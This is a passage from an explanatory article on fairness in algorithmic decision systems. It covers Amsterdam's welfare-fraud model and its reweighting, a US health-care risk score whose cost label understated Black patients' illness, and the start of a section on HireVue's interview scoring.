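The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation worthy" or not based on the judgments of city staff. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

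### Why the city chose false positive share

The city measured fairness by false positive share, which is the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so the burden should fall evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the flags.

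False positive share also has a practical advantage that the city did not cite. Investigators can calculate it by checking only the people the model flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, they also need to know how many unflagged people had nothing wrong with their applications, and nobody investigates most unflagged people.

When base rates differ, two groups can be equal on this measure while people with sound applications face a higher risk of a wrongful flag in one group than in the other. Suppose 47% of one group's applications and 60% of another's deserve investigation, and the model wrongly flags 15% of all applications in each group. Sound applications make up 53% of the first group's total but only 40% of the second's, so their chance of being wrongly flagged is about 28% in the first group and 37.5% in the second.

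Another Amsterdam team, working on a model that scores addresses for investigation, chose equal false positive rates for a similar reason. The team wrote on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, that it cared most about the addresses where an investigation was not warranted.

### One model, biased in both directions

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model, before the city corrected it. The last two rows follow from the others.

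| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (implied) | 47% | 60% |
| False negative rate (implied) | 56% | 41% |

Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group with nothing wrong, because both figures have the same numerator. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the base rate. For Dutch applicants, 13.70/25.86 is 53%, so the base rate is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68/43.88 is 40%, so the base rate is 60%.

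The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants when judged by its false positive rate, because it flagged those with nothing wrong at 1.7 times the rate of Dutch applicants with nothing wrong. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes, so the model was biased against them when judged by its false discovery rate. The two groups' base rates were so far apart that no useful model could have equalised every metric.

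Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind these figures. They most likely come from the city's training and test data on past investigations, since base rates of 47% and 60% fit a dataset in which just over half the cases were positive. Live applications are unlikely to contain so many positive cases, since caseworkers flag about 7% of people. However, the ratio of the two false positive shares is 1.29, close to the 30% gap that Lighthouse Reports gives for a later trial on recent applications, so the figures could come from that trial instead. If they do come from past investigations, they don't mean that the model would have flagged half of all non-Dutch applicants.

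The percentages also suggest the sample size. The smallest whole numbers that reproduce the non-Dutch column are 345 applicants, with 183 flagged and 61 of those flagged wrongly. For Dutch applicants, 876 people with 303 flagged and 120 of those flagged wrongly fit to within a hundredth of a percentage point. If those are the real counts, the 18-point gap in false positive rates has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 27 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the four-point gap in false positive share, the measure the city had chosen, has an interval from just below zero to almost nine points, so the sample would have been too small to establish a gap on that measure.

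### The test on recent applications

In May 2022 the city ran the original model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

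The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do. They showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace, and the team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct this.

### How reweighting works

Normally every past case counts once in training. Reweighting makes a mistake on some cases count for more and a mistake on others count for less, without changing any label. The standard method, by Kamiran and Calders, chooses weights that remove the link between group and label. The weight for each combination of group and label is

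weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / combination's actual share of all cases

In an invented set of 1,000 past cases, 600 people have a Western nationality and 400 have a non-Western one. The label "investigation worthy" is attached to 270 of the Western cases (45%) and 240 of the non-Western cases (60%), which is 51% of all cases. If group and label were unrelated, 51% of the 600 Western cases, or 306, would have the label. Only 270 do, so each of those 270 gets a weight of 306/270, or about 1.13.

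| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 | gains |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 | loses |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 | loses |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 | gains |

In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 51%, so features that are common among non-Western applicants are less useful to the model as signs of trouble. Each of Amsterdam's four weights moved in the same direction as its counterpart in the table, although the published accounts don't give their values.

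*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows how reweighting changes individual scores in the simplest case, a logistic regression that includes group as an input. Reweighting lowers every score in a group whose base rate is above the overall rate and raises every score in a group whose base rate is below it. The shift is larger when the two rates are further apart. It applies to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of having the property to the chance of lacking it. In the example, a non-Western applicant's score of 0.60 would fall to 0.51, below Amsterdam's threshold, and a Western applicant's score of 0.52 would rise to 0.58, above it.

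Reweighting takes flags away from one group and adds them to another. Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect in 3,000 simulated datasets modelled on health care, where a flag brings help. When the group with the higher base rate was a minority, reweighting raised the share of its true cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this deterioration. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap between groups would not have noticed the deterioration. The minority was harmed more because the overall base rate is always closer to the larger group's.

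In Amsterdam, a flag led to an investigation rather than help, so the burden shifted the other way, onto Western applicants. The size of the shift is harder to predict than in the simulations because Smart Check did not receive nationality as an input. The weights could act only through other features correlated with nationality.

### The effect on nationality and on parents

After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which was what the city wanted. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. The city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and it remained.

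The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have equal false positive, false negative and false discovery rates all at once. But any two of the three can be equal, and a better model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting did not make this model better in that sense, and mostly changed which applicants were flagged.

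The gap also grew for full-time parents. Before the correction, those with nothing wrong in their applications were already more likely to be flagged than other such applicants, and afterwards the difference was larger. The weights depended only on nationality and label, so nothing in training protected any other group. The Western cases that gained weight may have included many parents, which would have raised the scores of people with similar applications, but nobody has published a test of this. A city spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The problem came to light because Lighthouse Reports asked for results on parenthood.

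European data protection law barred the city from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind, to the reporters' knowledge. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in actual use are still scarce. In Amsterdam, the reporters had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data or exactly match its earlier results for the reweighted model.

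### The 2023 pilot

Between April and August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags now led to investigations. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test. Investigations rose instead of falling, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

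The city's own summary, on its Openresearch.amsterdam project page, is more favourable. It reports that in the final evaluation the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on false positives, and neither gives enough detail to show which is right. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no parallel group to compare it with. If so, any comparison with the old method is between different applicants at different times, which weakens both accounts.

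Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that the pilot would not continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

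### Why the gaps may have reversed

The rise in investigations is easier to explain than the reversal. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive gives scores that are too high when positive cases are rarer. If the true base rate among live applicants were 7%, and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation. The threshold would have to be about 0.94 for an application scoring exactly at the threshold to have a 56% chance. This estimate is rough, because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but it supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

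A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags in every group, but there is no particular reason to think it would have removed the difference between the groups.

The change in base rates doesn't explain the reversal either. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that if only the base rates change, and people with and without the property otherwise look the same as before, each group's false positive rate stays the same. False positive share does change, because it is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing wrong. If the city had equalised false positive share at base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, the false positive rate would have been 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The two measures are almost equal among live applicants, because most have nothing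 wrong, so non-Dutch applicants should have been wrongly flagged more often. In the pilot, Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often.

Reweighting may have overcorrected. The weights depend on base rates in the training data, not on how unequal the model's errors are, so they can correct too much. This happened with a decision tree, one of the six kinds of model that Ionescu and colleagues tested. Before reweighting, it missed true cases at almost the same rate in both groups, but afterward the rates differed by 4.3 points. In Amsterdam, though, reweighting had already produced near-equality by nationality before the pilot, and the gender gap, which reweighting did not directly address, also reversed.

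That makes a change in the applicants more plausible. The earlier test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, and people applying in mid-2023 may have differed in ways that affected the model's results. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, apparently about the city's address model, shows how much the choice of test cases can change such results. The measured gap in false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16 when the team tested on a mix of old and new cases instead of only the newest. For Smart Check, nobody has published a comparison of the two sets of applicants.

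Chance alone may explain the gender gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women (a 22% relative difference), the 2.2-point gap would have a 95% interval from about −1 to 5 points, which includes zero. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the interval would only just exclude zero. The published accounts give the ratio without an interval, so the pilot is weak evidence that the model was biased against women. It is equally weak evidence that the model was fair, which the city had set out to show.

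De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. They had a statistical case, since with a few thousand more applications they could have determined whether the gaps were real. But the applicants would have faced real investigations during the testing.

### Whether to build such a system at all

Some critics would have objected even if the pilot had gone well. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates that advised the city, called for an end to the project in March 2022. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. The city dropped age and some other features in response, but continued the project.

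Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who informally advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as migrant women. The result for parents supports his general worry, because correcting for one group left another worse off. De Zwart also argued that using the model unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it needed to take that risk. Amnesty International (2023) considers it virtually impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination, and opposes using them for such decisions.

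Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Many of de Zwart's objections apply to these caseworkers as well. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

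Berkers is right that a biased model can still improve on a more biased office, but the pilot didn't show that this model did. If it found no more real problems than caseworkers did and caused more investigations, the city had little benefit to weigh against the risk de Zwart described. The comparison did give the city a reason to correct its caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

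De Zwart suggested using the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. A wrongful flag would then harm the person much less, though the city would still have to check whom the system overlooked.

### What the caseworkers' judgments measured

All of these results count the judgments of city staff as correct. Amsterdam had no independent record of which applications were really unlawful, whereas the UK police test could check whether two photographs showed the same person. Amsterdam's label also grouped together investigations that ended in a rejection, a smaller payment or the correction of a paperwork error. A model that is good at predicting paperwork errors may be poor at finding people who claim money they are not entitled to.

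The label also came only from people the city had already investigated. If caseworkers tended to overlook a certain kind of wrongful claim, the training data would contain few examples of it. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab warned that if caseworkers judged one group more harshly, the model would learn to do the same. The team behind the address model wrote that "in this case we generally trust the labels". The city had less reason to trust Smart Check's labels, because it had found bias in its caseworkers' choices and conceded that the label was subjective.

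The city could have tested the label by asking several investigators to judge the same applications independently, without seeing names or nationalities. Agreement would have shown that the judgments were consistent, though not that they were correct. Investigating a random sample of applications, flagged or not, would have shown what the usual selection missed. Training on a different label would have required a better record of wrongful claims, and the published accounts don't mention one.

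Without such checks, the city could not tell a biased model from biased judgments by investigators. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 100 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 60 of those flagged in each group have made a wrongful claim. The model has then mistakenly flagged 40 people in each group. But if investigators are stricter with non-Dutch applicants and find fault with 10 of the 40 whose claims are sound, the city will record 30 mistaken flags for non-Dutch applicants and 40 for Dutch ones. The model will appear biased against Dutch applicants, as it did in the pilot. Correcting this apparent bias would send more non-Dutch people with sound claims to the same investigators.

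## A US health-care risk score: replacing the predicted label

A US health-care score ranked patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Amsterdam had no better record against which to check the caseworkers' decisions it trained its model on, but researchers studying the US score could compare it with the same patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, even though the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The remedy was to train the model to predict something other than cost.

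### Choosing patients for extra care

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which might offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to patients with complicated health problems. Places are expensive, so health systems and insurers use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest commercial products of this kind.

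The software uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

Using this prediction to choose patients assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme and that the patients with the highest costs are the sickest. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the second assumption is weak because costs reflect access to care as well as health. If two people are equally ill but only one can get to a specialist, that person will have higher costs. Six years before the study, Shadmi and Freund (2013) warned in *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions*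 that models relying on past use of services could select patients inequitably.

Cost still seemed a reasonable choice. Insurers record it well, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, data that outside auditors rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured and grouped by the race they had reported to the hospital.

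At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function and cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier clinical research links differences of that size to changes in the death rate of about 8% and 30%, respectively.

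To show how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure shows how large the gap was, but a better model would not necessarily reach it. The exchanges relied on conditions recorded during the year being predicted, and that information is not available when a prediction is made. The models that the researchers later trained to predict health raised the Black share by much less.

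### Why the usual checks found nothing

Black patients were so much sicker on average than white patients that the score selected too few of them, even though it selected them at a higher rate. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so roughly 4.5% of Black patients qualified automatically, compared with 2.8% of white patients. An auditor who compared selection rates would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

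The score would also have passed a calibration check against cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same average costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The bias arose because the relationship between cost and health differed for Black and white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients. They had fewer hospital operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport problems, the difficulty of leaving work or children for an appointment, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They could not determine how much each one mattered.

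An invented example shows why no check against cost can reveal such a fault. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 30 of whom are sick. In the first group, all 30 sick people incur high costs. In the second, only 20 do, because the other 10 can't get treatment. Nobody who is well incurs high costs, and a model predicts high cost perfectly.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 30 | 30 |
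| People with high costs | 30 | 20 |
| People flagged | 30 | 20 |
| High-cost people missed | 0 | 0 |
| Low-cost people wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Sick people missed | 0 | 10 |

The model predicts cost perfectly, so its false positive, false negative and false discovery rates for cost are zero in both groups. It therefore falls under the exception for perfect prediction in the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. But it still misses a third of the sick people in the second group (a false negative rate of 33%) and none in the first.

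Better training can't help, because the model already predicts its label perfectly. It misses the same sick people that the label misses, who number 10 of the 30 in the example.

Forcing equal selection rates does little for the second group either. Suppose the operator flags 25 people in each group. Five sick people in the first group are no longer flagged, and five more people in the second group are. The model gives the same score to the second group's 10 untreated sick people and its 70 well ones, so the operator has to pick the five at random. On average, fewer than one of them will be sick. The gap narrows mainly because the first group is now worse off.

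### Training on a different label

Relabelling changes what the model learns to predict and keeps the patients, inputs and training method the same. The developer lists recorded quantities that could stand in for the construct, trains one model on each, and compares which patients each model selects. Obermeyer and colleagues tried total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year as labels. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

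The table describes the patients whom each model placed above the 97th percentile. The last three columns give those patients' share of all costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

| Label | Black patients | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

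Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%, while the models' predictive performance changed much less. An insurer that wanted only to find expensive patients would do somewhat worse with the chronic-conditions model. But care management mostly works by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and the two models were almost equally good for that purpose. The patients selected by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.2% for the chronic-conditions model.

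Doctors' review did not make up for the bad label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Part of this reduction may be due to the choice of measure, because the test counted chronic conditions and the new label included a measure of health. The test also used past data, and in 2019 the researchers still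 only hoped that the improvements would reach a future version of the product.

Relabelling avoids some of the difficulties in the earlier cases. It doesn't require data on race, whereas Amsterdam's reweighting required data on nationality, and the operator doesn't have to choose different thresholds for different groups. But it does require better data on what the score is meant to measure.

### When cost is the only label available

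A developer without health records can still reduce the harm by removing some inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this on the public version of the hospital data, a synthetic dataset that imitates the real records. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 inputs and the other on 128 inputs describing current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details.

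They then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, than the larger model did, regardless of how many places the programme had.

Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one had higher costs last year. That patient probably has better access to care and will probably cost more again. If better care makes the patient less likely to deteriorate, past cost raises the prediction for the person with less need. Among people who are alike on the other inputs, an input like this is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removing such an input improves predictions of the true outcome.

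To apply this rule, developers need some knowledge of the true outcome, which they usually lack. The researchers suggest measuring the outcome for a small sample of people, or checking how the choice of inputs changes under a range of plausible assumptions. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the usual advice to include more information still holds.

### Diagnoses depend on access too

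A chronic condition appears in the records only if the patient sees a doctor who recognises it and writes it down. The new label is therefore another proxy, and some of what distorts costs will distort it too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a review of the field, warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources rather than differences in disease. Physical measurements can also be biased. The review notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups.

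In the earlier example, suppose that six of the 10 untreated sick people in the second group have a recorded diagnosis. A perfect predictor of diagnoses would find 26 of the 30 sick people and miss four. The false negative rate for sickness would fall from 33% to 13%, but an audit that treated diagnoses as the truth would report no errors.

The figures of 4.8 and 3.8 count only recorded conditions, so if doctors underdiagnose Black patients more than white patients, the true gap is larger than the original study reported. The laboratory results make it unlikely that diagnosis habits created the gap, though these results exist only for patients who were tested.

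*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* provides some further support for the new label, but only for the patients at highest risk. It compares labels using a measure based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.47 when the label was total cost, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the differences between races were all statistically significant. These differences matter for a programme like the hospital's, because doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile.

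A proxy's errors can also vary with treatment. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) uses a high number of chronic conditions as the true outcome and high cost as its proxy. The proxy's false positive and false negative rates differed substantially between patients in the care programme and those outside it. Enrolment was not random, so the programme may not have caused the difference. But a hospital that retrains its score on patients who have been in the programme should not assume that cost indicates illness equally well for them and for other patients.

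### Treating health as an unobserved variable

If every available label is flawed, another option is to use several at once. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) treats health as a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly but that affects several things people can record. It uses eight indicators: the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, diabetes severity, anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total cost and avoidable cost.

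The model assumes that each indicator is partly health and partly its own error:

indicator = strength of its link to health × health + error

If the indicators' errors are unrelated to each other, any correlation between two indicators must come from health. With everything on a standard scale, that correlation equals the product of the two indicators' links to health. Suppose three indicators have correlations of 0.48 (first and second), 0.40 (first and third) and 0.30 (second and third). The square of the first link is then 0.48 × 0.40/0.30, or 0.64, so the first link is 0.8. The other two are 0.6 and 0.5. The model can therefore estimate how closely each indicator tracks health without a direct measurement of health.

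Boeschoten and colleagues applied this to the same public data as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. They could not reproduce the commercial score exactly, so they built a substitute that had a rank correlation of 0.82 with it. They estimated how patients' earlier records and race predict latent health. When calculating scores, they set everyone's race to Black, so that two patients with identical records would get the same score.

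The journal version, *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (2021), gives the difference in chronic conditions between white and Black patients with the same score.

| Score | White patients compared with Black patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts cost | 0.96 fewer conditions | 0.86 to 1.06 fewer |
| Predicts cost, corrected for race | 0.58 fewer | 0.48 to 0.68 fewer |
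| Predicts latent health | 0.05 fewer | 0.11 fewer to 0.01 more |

The middle row shows an ordinary fairness correction applied to the wrong label, which removed only 40% of the gap. With latent health as the target, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

That last result is less conclusive than it looks. The test measured the gap in chronic conditions, and these are one of the eight indicators that define latent health, so a score built partly to predict them should do well. The published comparison also has no model trained on chronic conditions alone, so it shows that the latent score does better than a corrected cost score, but not that it does better than simple relabelling.

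The method also depends on the errors being unrelated, which is hard to believe here. Avoidable cost is part of total cost, so an error in one will often be an error in the other. Access to care affects both costs and diagnoses, so the model's estimate of health will include some of that shared effect. The method assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors as well. Setting everyone's race to the same value removes any remaining effect of race on the score. This would be a mistake if Black patients were more likely to become ill than white patients with identical records, because the score would then leave out a real difference in need.

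The approach may be more useful for checking labels than for producing scores. Boeschoten and colleagues also let the link between an indicator and health differ by race. At the same level of latent health, white patients' costs were 21.9% higher than Black patients' (interval 18.7% to 25.2%), which is an estimate of the cost label's bias. Avoidable cost differed much less between the groups, which suggests it is the fairer cost measure.

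Obermeyer and colleagues had tried the number of chronic conditions as a replacement label, but it also differed considerably by race among patients with equal latent health. The paper is inconsistent about which group had more conditions. Relabelling corrects too little if white patients had more, and may correct too much if Black patients did.

A check like this can find an indicator that is inconsistent with the others, but not an error they all share. If every record understated Black patients' illness to the same degree, the model's estimates would make them appear healthier than they are.

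### Need, or benefit from help

Choosing patients by a better measure of health still relies on the first assumption, that the sickest patients benefit most. A patient on a ventilator is very ill, but a care coordinator can do little to help. A patient whose insurer has just refused to pay for insulin may be less ill but much easier to help.

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tested a score that predicts how much patients will benefit from care management. The study covered 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A model used past records to estimate each patient's emergency visits and hospital stays with and without care management, then ranked patients by the difference. One group of clinics switched to this ranking in September 2024, while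 another continued to rank patients by risk.

The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20.4%. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking favoured patients with newer diagnoses, fewer conditions and more practical obstacles, such as a refused prescription. A score trained on the number of chronic conditions could easily miss these patients.

Clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than the expected 188. This is a very large effect for reordering a list, and there are reasons for caution. The clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers worked for Waymark, the company that provided the care and could profit from the algorithm. Staff engaged only 31% of the patients, and the reported reduction among those patients accounts for about 64 of the 92 fewer visits and stays. The rest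 would have to come from patients who received no help, which could reflect chance or other differences between the clinics.

The reduction was 65 visits for Black patients and 106 for white patients. The intervals overlap widely, so the study neither established a difference nor ruled out a substantial one. Predicted benefit is also a proxy. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without help, and the outcome is still the use of services, which depends on access.

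### The labels in use and the legal duty

Sheth and colleagues write that Medicaid programmes still typically choose patients with scores that predict future cost, or future emergency and hospital use. The label based on emergency and hospital use resembles the avoidable-cost label, which selected more Black patients than total cost did but fewer than the chronic-conditions label did.

US law now covers such tools in general terms. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include tools for risk prediction (Fierce Healthcare, *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*) and even paper flowcharts for deciding whom to treat first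 (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*). Organisations that use the tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination (The Salus Group, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*).

A federal court vacated some of the rule's provisions in October 2025. The health department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) says the others remain in force, and the duty on decision tools appears to be among them.

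A hospital could try to meet such a general duty by comparing the diagnoses and laboratory results of Black and white patients with the same score, the check that exposed the problem in 2019. This requires only the scores and the hospital's own records, not access to the model or its training data. Checking the score against cost would be less useful because it would probably find nothing wrong.

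## HireVue's interview scoring: penalising group differences in hiring tests

HireVue, a US company, sells software that scores recorded job interviews. To keep the scores from favouring some groups, its researchers penalise differences between groups' average scores when they train the models. In a test on applicants for teaching jobs, a strong penalty removed 93% of the gap between Black and white applicants, but the scores predicted later job ratings somewhat less accurately. The researchers who examined the health-care score could compare its label with laboratory results. Employers rarely have such a check, because job performance is usually recorded as another person's opinion.

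### From a recorded answer to a score

The applicant records answers to a fixed set of questions on a webcam, with no interviewer present. Software transcribes the speech and turns the text into numbers. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model in detail. All five researchers worked at HireVue.

Their model has 16,285 inputs. Of these, 15,517 each record whether the applicant used a particular word. The other 768 come from RoBERTa, a language model that takes account of context, so it can distinguish a baseball bat from the animal. The scoring model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Training chooses weights that bring the scores close to the job ratings of people the employer has already hired.

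HireVue's custom assessments predict an outcome the employer chooses, such as sales, length of employment or performance reviews, according to *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) by ORCAA, a consultancy that HireVue engaged. The pre-built assessments score general competencies, such as communication, adaptability and dependability. Their models are designed to reproduce the scores that trained human reviewers would give, or that the applicant would get in psychometric tests.

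In the use case ORCAA examined, the software ranked applicants by their competency scores. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding whether a hiring test harms a group. Under it, a test has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70, so the test fails. The employer would have to select at least 40 women to pass.

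The ratio is unreliable for small groups. An employer that selects four of ten men and three of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.75, but would have passed by selecting one more woman. According to ORCAA, HireVue therefore accepts a ratio above 0.8 only with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It also tests whether chance could explain the difference. HireVue does not release an assessment if the gap is both large and statistically significant. If the evidence is mixed, it advises customers not to reject anyone based on the score.

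US civil rights law prohibits holding applicants to different standards based on group membership. Rottman and colleagues therefore rule out the simplest way to pass, which would be to adjust scores separately for each group, for example by ranking applicants only against others of the same race. Developers need data on race, sex and age to build a model with either of their two methods, but the finished model scores each applicant without it.

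### Removing the inputs that drive the gap

Leaving race and sex out of the inputs is not enough to prevent bias, because the way people speak can reveal both. If managers give men lower ratings, a model might learn to reward the phrase "my husband", which is unrelated to the applicant's work but suggests that the speaker is a woman.

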